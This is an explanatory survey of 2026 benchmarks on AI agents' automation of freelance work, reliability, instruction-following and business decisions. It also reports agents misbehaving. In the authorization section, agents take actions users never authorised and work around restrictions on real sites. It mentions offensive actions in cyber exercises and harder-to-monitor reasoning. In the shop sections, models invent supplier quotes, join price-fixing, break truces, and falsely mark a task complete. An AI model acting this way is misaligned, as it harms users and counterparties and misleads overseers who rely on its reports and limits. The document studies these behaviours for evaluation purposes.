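Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The highest earlier rate was 4.2%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

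The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. That figure was provisional because evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs both now publish 15.8%, which probably includes the missing projects, since 35 successes out of 218 would be 16.1% and 38 out of 240 would be 15.8%. With 240 projects, the 95% interval around 15.8% from chance alone is about 12% to 21%, still far above the 2.5% at launch.

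Part of the increase comes from a better setup. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project. In the 2026 tests, the default was $50, and Claude Fable 5 had $150 because it costs more to run. Agents could also work for up to 24 hours in a desktop environment with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for revision, which the Center for AI Safety found improved the results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the same setup as Claude Fable 5 apart from the budget, so most of the difference between their results probably comes from the model.

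An automation rate of 15.8% doesn't mean that a client could save 15.8% of the cost. If Claude Fable 5 used its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950 in computing, compared with the $633 that freelancers charged on average. The real cost was lower, because most projects finished under the limit. But a client would also have to spend time checking which results were acceptable, and pay a freelancer to redo the rest.

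Checking the work can be difficult. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Another project asked for a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but a close look at the prongs holding the stone showed that it was still not professional work.

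AI judges miss many of these faults. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opens the files in ordinary programs and inspects them as a client would, and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. On newer models' work, its scores were far too high, at 17.9% instead of 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% instead of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, though it ranked the models in nearly the right order. This is a reason to be careful with benchmarks that use AI judges on this kind of work, since higher scores could partly mean that models are getting better at producing work that looks finished.

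The index also doesn't fit METR's time-horizon approach, because agents' success rate stays flat or rises slightly as the time the professional needed increases. An agent may take minutes to write a program that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe a short piece of music. A time horizon measured on software therefore can't predict which freelance jobs an agent will complete.

The 15.8% figure also covers only part of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require talking to a client, such as tutoring, which may be hard for agents. But they also left out back-end programming, which agents do comparatively well, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on their platform. The final projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and include much more visual and audio work than most agent benchmarks do.

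Scale Labs' July leaderboard includes no model newer than Claude Fable 5. Newer models would probably do better, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 50.0% on its internal design tasks and Claude Fable 5 scored 35.8%. These scores aren't enough to estimate GPT-6 Astra's automation rate on the freelance projects, because OpenAI's tasks may be much easier or narrower.

### Why other work benchmarks give higher scores

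Results are more favourable on other tests of professional work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports that in 2025 AI systems could match or outperform up to 47% of industry professionals on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from a wide range of professions. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index that year was 2.5%.

AI scores lower on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval, even though both tests compare it with professionals. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the gap to the type of work. They say GDPval tests tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, whereas Remote Labor Index projects require a complete product. For example, an agent could write a good proposal for an advertisement but be unable to animate it.

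Agents' Last Exam tests long professional workflows with results that graders can verify. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the current version has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon leads, passing 45.9% of them, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%. The difference is four tasks, which is too few to read much into the ranking.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office workflows, compared with 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 17.4% for Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has added a version of the benchmark to its index. That version uses a private test set, which reduces the risk that models were trained on the test material.

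The differences look smaller when the comparison uses the same model.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Claude Fable 5 | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | 15.8% | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| AutomationBench | Workflows across business applications | 17.4% | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Agents' Last Exam, pass rate | Long professional workflows | 22.0% | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, version 1.1) |
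| GDPval | Common professional tasks | – | up to 47% (2025) |

Claude Fable 5's score on Agents' Last Exam dates from June, when The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reported the leading results. Claude Fable 5 scored between 16% and 22% on three quite different tests. Much of the apparent gap between the Remote Labor Index and the other two tests exists because those two include newer models.

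Performance still depends on the type of work. GPT-5.5 narrowly beat Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, but completed fewer than half as many of the freelance projects. A model can do well on work with a verifiable answer and much worse on work that has to look or sound professional.

Partial credit also makes results differ, as it does on OSWorld 2.0. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6 Astra has a pass rate of 42.6% but an average score of 73.1%. OpenAI's announcement gives a third figure, 59.3%. It may come from a different version or set of tasks, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the results on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. The Remote Labor Index gives no partial credit in its automation rate. None of these percentages measures the share of a profession's work that an agent could take over.

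### What has happened to demand for freelancers

Clients can start hiring fewer people before agents can complete whole projects. Someone who used to pay $50 for a translation may now get an adequate one from a chatbot. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand for freelance work was shifting as AI use grew, and that clients were asking for AI skills in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways.

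Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) summarises the study's figures on pay, which compare AI-related jobs with others in the same subcategory and month. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related jobs, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Hourly contracts for AI-related work involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The fixed-price and hourly jobs are separate samples, but the simplest explanation is that AI-related jobs pay more mainly because they involve more work.

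These are associations from data up to April 2026, so they don't show that adding AI to a job makes it larger. They also don't show whether freelancers as a group gained or lost, because a few large AI projects could appear while many small jobs disappear. OpenAI and Upwork have a commercial interest in finding that AI creates work for freelancers.

Evidence on overall demand is less encouraging. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes an analysis by two UCLA researchers of about 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. In the job categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers' education, work history and ratings also became weaker predictors of who would get hired, while their hourly rates became stronger ones. Clients seem to care more about price and less about expertise when AI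 can supply some of that expertise.

Small jobs appear to have declined most. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing client activity on contracts of $500 or less. The data firm Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 main categories, including 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell 29.3%, while postings across the whole market fell 19.1%.

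Vollna's declines are much larger than the 7% in the UCLA analysis, but they come from raw counts, which also reflect the economy, competition from other platforms and any changes to Upwork. The full drop therefore can't be attributed to AI without further evidence. The UCLA figure is a better estimate of AI's effect, although it too could include other changes that affected the exposed categories after 2022.

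The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200, well within the price range where Upwork saw demand weaken, but agents still failed most of the index's projects in mid-2026. Clients may be using AI for simpler jobs than those in the index, doing part of the work themselves, or accepting results that the evaluators would have rejected. For example, a shop owner may be satisfied with a free poster that falls short of professional standards.

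## How consistent agents are and whether they keep to their instructions

An agent that designs posters can be useful if only one of several attempts is good, but an agent that pays invoices has to get every one right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle refunds, bookings and cancellations for simulated customers under a company's rules.

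If an agent has a 75% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 1 − 0.25^4 = 99.6%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.75^4 = 31.6%.

### Whether attempts are independent

Applying these formulas to a benchmark's average success rate assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent, but difficulty varies widely in METR's data. METR runs each task six times. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

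If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50%. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would have the same overall rate, but the other two measures would be very different.

| Difficulty of the tasks | Success rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 50% chance of success | 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% |
| A third always succeed, a third always fail, a third have a 50% chance | 50% | 64.6% | 35.4% |

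Retrying helps much less in the second case, because the agent can't solve a third of the tasks however many times it tries. But its results are far more consistent than you would expect from its success rate.

This helps a user who repeatedly gives an agent the same kinds of task. If the user stops delegating the third that always fails, the success rate on the remaining tasks is 75%, as in the first example, but pass^4 is 53% instead of 31.6%. If the user delegates only the third that always succeeds, both figures are close to 100%. However, the user has to be able to tell whether the agent succeeded, and a one-off task gives them no earlier attempts to learn from. Even six successes in a row don't establish that an agent will always succeed at a task, because an agent with a true success rate of 90% will succeed in all six runs 53% of the time.

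Other repeated tests also show successes and failures clustering by task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. On SRE-Bench, where the agent has to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved 96% within four.

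In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 30 tasks three times with each of 24 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort. Agents completed the task without doing anything unauthorised in 75.7% of runs, and in all three runs in 63.6% of cases. If every run had independently had a 75.7% chance of success, all three would have succeeded in about 43% of cases.

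Clustering also affects the length of task an agent can do dependably. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. Averaged over models, the ordinary 50% horizon is 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as this. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6, that ratio would reduce the 12-hour horizon to about five hours. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, an even chance of four successes would require an 84% success rate on each run, and METR's curve for that model reaches 84% at a task length of about 43 minutes.

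### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. This would happen if a task consisted of many steps and the agent couldn't recover from failing any of them. The probability of completing a task of length *t* is then

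*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with an 80% chance at a one-hour task has a 64% chance at a two-hour one. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

The constant-failure-rate model roughly fitted the agents of early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The ratio fell to 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.6. A constant failure rate would give Claude Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR estimates about 70 minutes. The gap is too large for METR's choice of curve to explain.

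Ord has since abandoned the constant rate, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent's failure rate probably falls as it gets further into a task. However, the same data could arise without any decline if some tasks are harder than others, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote to the original paper. For example, an agent with a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half would have a 50% horizon of about three hours over the whole set and an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes. The ratio is 0.22, even though the agent's failure rate never changes within any task.

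Zhao proves more generally that when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. Repeated runs help distinguish these cases. In Zhao's model, the ratio of 2.3–2.4 for four successes out of four corresponds to a rising failure rate, the opposite of Ord's revised conclusion.

That result also depends on the assumption that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple calculations. The model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when they were the whole task, but in only 72% when they were the first half of a 48-step task. The drop was larger for a second open model. The main cause appeared to be the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

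The experiment shows that the assumption of a constant failure rate can be wrong, but small models doing arithmetic are weak evidence about leading agents. It is therefore unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work. Recent agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant rate would predict from their long 50% horizons, and this finding is more useful for deciding what to delegate.

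### Reliability has improved less than accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability, adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts. Robustness is how well an agent copes when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety combines how often the agent breaks rules with how serious the consequences are.

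The study measured these dimensions with twelve metrics on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks, and the airline section of τ-bench. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They ran each task five times, reworded each instruction in five ways, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

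Over this period, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models coped well with broken tools, but some did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. This limits what a user can learn from past successes, since later requests will rarely use exactly the same words. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

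Results on predictability were mixed. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they hadn't become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on each one is well calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the user find the failures.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score so that good averages couldn't hide rare disasters. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench than older ones. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation.

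Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study, even though an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent, because current agents are far from perfect and two agents with the same accuracy can pose very different problems. An agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to debug and supervise than one that fails on different tasks each time. They accept that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone brainstorming names for a café, for example, wants different suggestions on each run.

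A more serious problem is how the study scores consistent outcomes. The score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore drops from a perfect 1 to 0, although it has become more useful. Scores on this metric can rise slowly even while the number of tasks that agents get right every time is growing. Pass^k would show that growth more directly.

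The study also used only one harness per benchmark, and its newest models were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers turned off random sampling of the models' output where possible, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than they were in the study.

### When instructions leave something out

An agent can also do the wrong thing because its instructions are incomplete. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this with 69 routine jobs in maintaining software systems, such as deleting old files or silencing an alert. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. A vague version might refer to "the old one" when several things matched. No one approved the agents' individual actions.

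Across five combinations of model and harness, agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 27–46% of all runs. They often didn't act at all, and among the runs in which they did, the rate was 56–68%. The clarity of the target mattered most. When agents acted on an exactly named target, they did the right thing and nothing more in 68% of runs, compared with 9% for the vaguest targets. The possible damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could affect shared or live systems.

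Even a careful guess will often be wrong when several targets fit, so it matters whether the agent asks. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38–45% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. The harness also had an effect. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's harness and in 10.5% in OpenCode. A user can avoid much of the problem by naming the exact file or account.

All of these models were small or fairly old. In *FDE-Gym*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on improving a simulated customer's software. The agents could question the customer's staff but lost points for taking up their time. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 matches an expert's solution.

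For the three leading models, leaving the relevant rules out of the instructions lowered the average score by 0.28. Making the request vague, or even directing it at the wrong problem, lowered it by only another 0.04, though the true loss could be as large as 0.14. The agents obtained 72–85% of the key facts that staff could provide, so they weren't simply guessing. Even when they obtained every key fact, they achieved at least 80% of the expert's improvement in only 37% of cases. Newer models therefore seem able to handle a vague request when someone can answer questions, but they still struggle to find and apply unstated rules.

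### Going beyond what the user authorised

An agent can complete a task without keeping to its limits. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks only for suggestions of emails to delete. Her agent deletes some itself, which goes beyond her request even though she loses nothing important.

The AuthorizationBench benchmark has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents overstepped. Agents took an action the user hadn't authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol in one harness, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3. Both models completed about 95% of the tasks, so a high completion rate was no sign that an agent would stay within its limits.

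Zhang and colleagues conclude that users can expect an agent to overstep on one in five delegated tasks. That probably overstates the risk in everyday use, because they built the tasks around situations in which agents had already gone wrong. But the grader checked only for actions listed in advance, so it could miss other violations.

More reasoning didn't reliably reduce how often agents overstepped. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, but Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Protection against attackers wouldn't be enough to prevent overstepping, because agents also did it under ordinary pressures. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 23.5% of runs under those pressures and in 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions.

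Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs in which they didn't. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping. In 313 runs the agent did both, and in 68% of those it asked only after its first unauthorised action. A rule requiring agents to ask would have to specify that they ask before acting.

OpenAI's results suggest that a newer model can do much better. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible cybersecurity exercises and measured how often they went beyond the target they were allowed to work on. Without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In another test, Astra never tried to get around a refusal from an automatic reviewer, even when it could have done so and had no other way to complete the task.

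Together with Astra's much lower failure rate on computer-use tasks, these results are good evidence of a real improvement. However, OpenAI designed the tests, and a score of 0% doesn't mean the true rate is zero. A model that oversteps in 2% of cases would have about a 13% chance of completing 100 cases without a violation. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, which could make any remaining violations harder to catch.

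Agents have overstepped their limits on real systems as well as in simulations. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic had also assessed earlier incidents in which its models took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. The models kept to the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to conceal what they had done. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, so mistaking reality for a simulation doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has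 told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for attacks, but it is less reassuring about agents that work around restrictions, because the October report included cases of this from internal use.

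## How well agents make decisions

Even an agent that strictly follows its instructions has to make decisions when the instructions don't specify what to do, choosing among options with uncertain results. If a user tells an agent to book an earlier dentist appointment, the agent is only carrying out an instruction. But if the user wants the earlier slot "if it's worth it" and the clinic charges $20 extra, the agent has to decide whether the earlier slot is worth $20 to the user.

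An agent's smallest decisions are choices within a task that has a fixed goal, such as which supplier to contact first or which experiment to run next. An agent also has to decide when to interrupt the user with a question. The largest decisions guide weeks or months of work, such as whether a new shop should keep paying for advertising that loses money at first.

### When to ask

Asking a question is worthwhile if the expected loss from guessing is greater than the burden of the interruption. Suppose an agent has a probability *q* of guessing wrong, a wrong guess would lose the user *L*, and the user values the time and attention a question takes at *c*. The agent should ask if *qL* > *c*, provided that the answer would settle the matter. An agent that is 90% sure its user would pay the $20 surcharge should ask if the user values that time and attention at less than $2. However, the agent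 has to estimate all three quantities, and agents' stated confidence is often a poor guide to which of their answers are wrong.

FDE-Gym tests this trade-off by charging agents for questioning a simulated customer's staff. The customer may also ask for the wrong thing. In one scenario, a vice president at a drilling company wants a daily summary email and a chat box, and rules out any changes to the system that classifies downtime. But that system is losing the company money, because it wrongly attributes some downtime to a contractor, and the resulting disputes delay the company's monthly credits.

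Yang and colleagues tested agents on 95 tasks, scored so that 1 would match an expert's solution and an agent that builds exactly what the customer asks for gets at most 0.2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average score, 0.56, and fully resolved 14 tasks. Deductions for contacting staff lowered the leading models' scores by 0.14–0.22 points. The benchmark's designers set the size of those deductions, and a real customer might be more willing to answer a few extra questions than they imply.

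### Why decisions are harder to score than code

A program can test code within minutes, but the results of a decision may take months to appear. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online marketplace in which a decision not to reorder one product left it out of stock for two weeks. The product then appeared less often in search results, and 59% of the lost sales came after it was back in stock. An evaluation of the decision that covered only those two weeks would have missed these later losses.

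Luck is another problem, because a careful choice can turn out badly and a reckless one can turn out well. Even without luck, one run may be a poor measure of how well an agent decides. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ran each model five times through the same simulated year, in which the same actions always have the same financial results. Qwen3.7-Max finished with between 6,290 and 358,790 yuan. Nearly all of that spread must have come from the agent's own behaviour, and in a real business luck would add to it.

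Decisions often have no single right answer. Two sensible owners may disagree about how much cash to keep in reserve, and since a real company follows only one path, nobody finds out what the other choice would have led to. Simulators can help. MiniCorp, for example, can return to a saved state and replay it with a different decision.

The replay is informative only if the simulated market behaves like a real one. Zeng and colleagues compared their simulated market with published research and found, for example, that a 10% price cut raised sales by about the amount expected from studies of real markets. They have not yet checked whether such results hold across separately generated versions of the market.

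### Choosing experiments

The best evidence that a model can match experts at making decisions comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in areas such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

The model under test acts as the researcher and describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one graphics processor and reports the results. The researcher then decides what to try next, and the process repeats until it has used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed. Human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same limits, so differences in programming skill couldn't affect the comparison.

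Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline. They then calculated a "compute multiplier", the processor time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier would be 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused to work on one of the eight problems, but its multiplier was 2.25 when compared with the experts on only the other seven. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The multiplier measures speed, not the quality of the final result. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 14.6 months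 since 2023.

The fixed coding agent makes the comparison cleaner, but it could have held the researchers back, because they couldn't see the code. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the coding as well as the researcher's job, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the coding agent, so the arrangement made little difference to the model. This check didn't include experts who normally write their own code, and they may have been held back more.

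The problems also had a fast and reliable score, which most decisions lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of them, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts in the baseline could still see their scores. But the drop suggests that models lose a lot of their advantage without a score to measure their progress.

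Experts were better than the models at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Neither the models nor the experts submitted a solution with a completely new component, so the test shows how well they choose and combine known methods.

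### A simulated year in business

Tests of longer-term decisions usually put an agent in charge of a shop. In Vending-Bench 2, by the AI safety company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and pay daily fees. Some suppliers try to take advantage of it, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

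Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard in July 2026 with an average final balance of $11,182 over five runs, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed. That is 22 times the starting money, but Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could make about $63,000.

Some of the models' success may come from dishonesty. In a competitive version of the test, Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also joined price-fixing schemes and broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Even so, Claude Opus 5 finished the 24 July round with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

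Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) says the model behaved better than its predecessors but did much worse at Vending-Bench than Claude Opus 4.7. In E-Commerce Bench, however, Opus 4.8 earned nearly twice as much as Opus 4.7. This may be because Vending-Bench's suppliers are language models, which an agent can talk into a lower price with a made-up quote, while E-Commerce Bench sets prices by fixed rules.

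In E-Commerce Bench, an agent starts with 100,000 yuan and runs up to four online shops for 365 simulated days. Of the 18 models that Fan and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, averaging 1,431,425 yuan at the end. Three models ended with less than they started with, and ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17 in two runs because it spent its cash on stock before any sales income arrived.

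There is no human baseline for the whole year, but the models' bargaining can be compared with that of an agent that always accepts the first quote. On a scale where 0 means paying the public reference price and 1 means paying the lowest price the supplier would accept, that agent scores 0.50. The models scored between 0.60 and 0.81, so they all did better, some only slightly.

The agents learned little from a year of trading. When they bought the same item from the same supplier again, 16 of the 18 models paid more than if they had made the same purchases in a random order. Every model bought from fraudulent suppliers, and 17 of the 18 made a larger share of their deals with these suppliers late in the year than early on. The agents could save notes that stayed available after older text dropped out of the context window, but only 2% of their tool calls involved these notes. Fan and colleagues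 work for Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max-Preview had the best score for learning.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful comparison between agents and people. It gave agents 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit to run an online shop for a simulated year, and tested eight models in two harnesses, three times each. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in the Hermes harness, finished with an average of 59,460 yuan. Three people with no experience of e-commerce averaged 217,610 yuan.

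Shi and colleagues also wrote a simple program that checked the shop every day, removed products that weren't selling or had supply problems, and filled the gaps from a daily market report. It made 24,480 yuan, which was more than six of the 16 combinations of model and harness made. The three people made, on average, more than three times as much as the best agent, though three is too few for a precise average. They had lower profit margins than Qwen3.7-Max (35% against 47%) but took almost five times as many orders.

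Part of the reason is that the people kept working, while many agents gradually did less or stuck with a mistaken belief. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that it couldn't save the shop, and then did nothing at 355 of its 523 remaining chances to act. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly assumed that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, and cut its range from 47 products to three. Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the end date and stopped adding products with 83 days left.

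In MiniCorp, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol fill the roles in an online retailer, including the chief executive and the heads of advertising and supply. Zeng and colleagues ran the company twice for 26 simulated weeks from the same starting point. In one run, they told the executives to accept early advertising losses to build future sales. That company spent about $1,700 on advertising and made a gross profit of $1,913 after advertising costs. The company without this guidance spent about $50 on advertising, sold less than $200 worth of goods and lost $7. A single pair of runs can't show how large the effect usually is, but the agents apparently didn't adopt a basic long-term strategy on their own.

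The company also struggled with sudden problems, such as a supplier that began shipping faulty goods. In 20 runs covering ten such problems, it took the right action 11 times and did part of what was needed in another four. In one case, the head of supply asked a colleague to pause 19 listings for products that had sold out. The colleague sent detailed replies and marked the task as complete, but didn't pause any of the listings.

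| Test | Starting money | Length | Comparison | Best average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500 | 1 year | Estimate for a good strategy: about $63,000 | $11,182 (Claude Opus 5) |
| E-Commerce Bench | 100,000 yuan | 365 days | Accepting the first quote (bargaining only) | 1,431,425 yuan (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| MerchantBench | 3,000 yuan, including deposit | 365 days | Three novices: 217,610 yuan; simple program: 24,480 yuan | 59,460 yuan (Qwen3.7-Max) |
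| MiniCorp | – | 26 weeks | Same company without guidance: $7 loss | $1,913 gross profit (GPT-5.6 Sol, one run) |

All these results come from models available by the summer of 2026. GPT-6 and the latest Claude models would probably do better, but the agents in MerchantBench would have to improve a great deal to match three beginners.

### Real shops

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge. The shop lost money. The agent sold tungsten cubes for less than they had cost and told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.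 It also said it would stop giving discounts, but resumed them within days.

Anthropic described the second phase that December in a report also titled *Project Vend* (2025). For this phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better tools for tracking costs and customers, and more detailed instructions. Weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

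Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which was less successful. It approved Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many weaknesses.

Shops that serve the public have done worse. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, with a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity, permits and job advertisements competently. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May Mona had spent over $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales. Its purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that weren't used in anything on the menu. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona lost track of earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window.

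Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Mona's repeated orders for things the café didn't need are better evidence of bad decisions than these losses, because new cafés run by people often lose money too.

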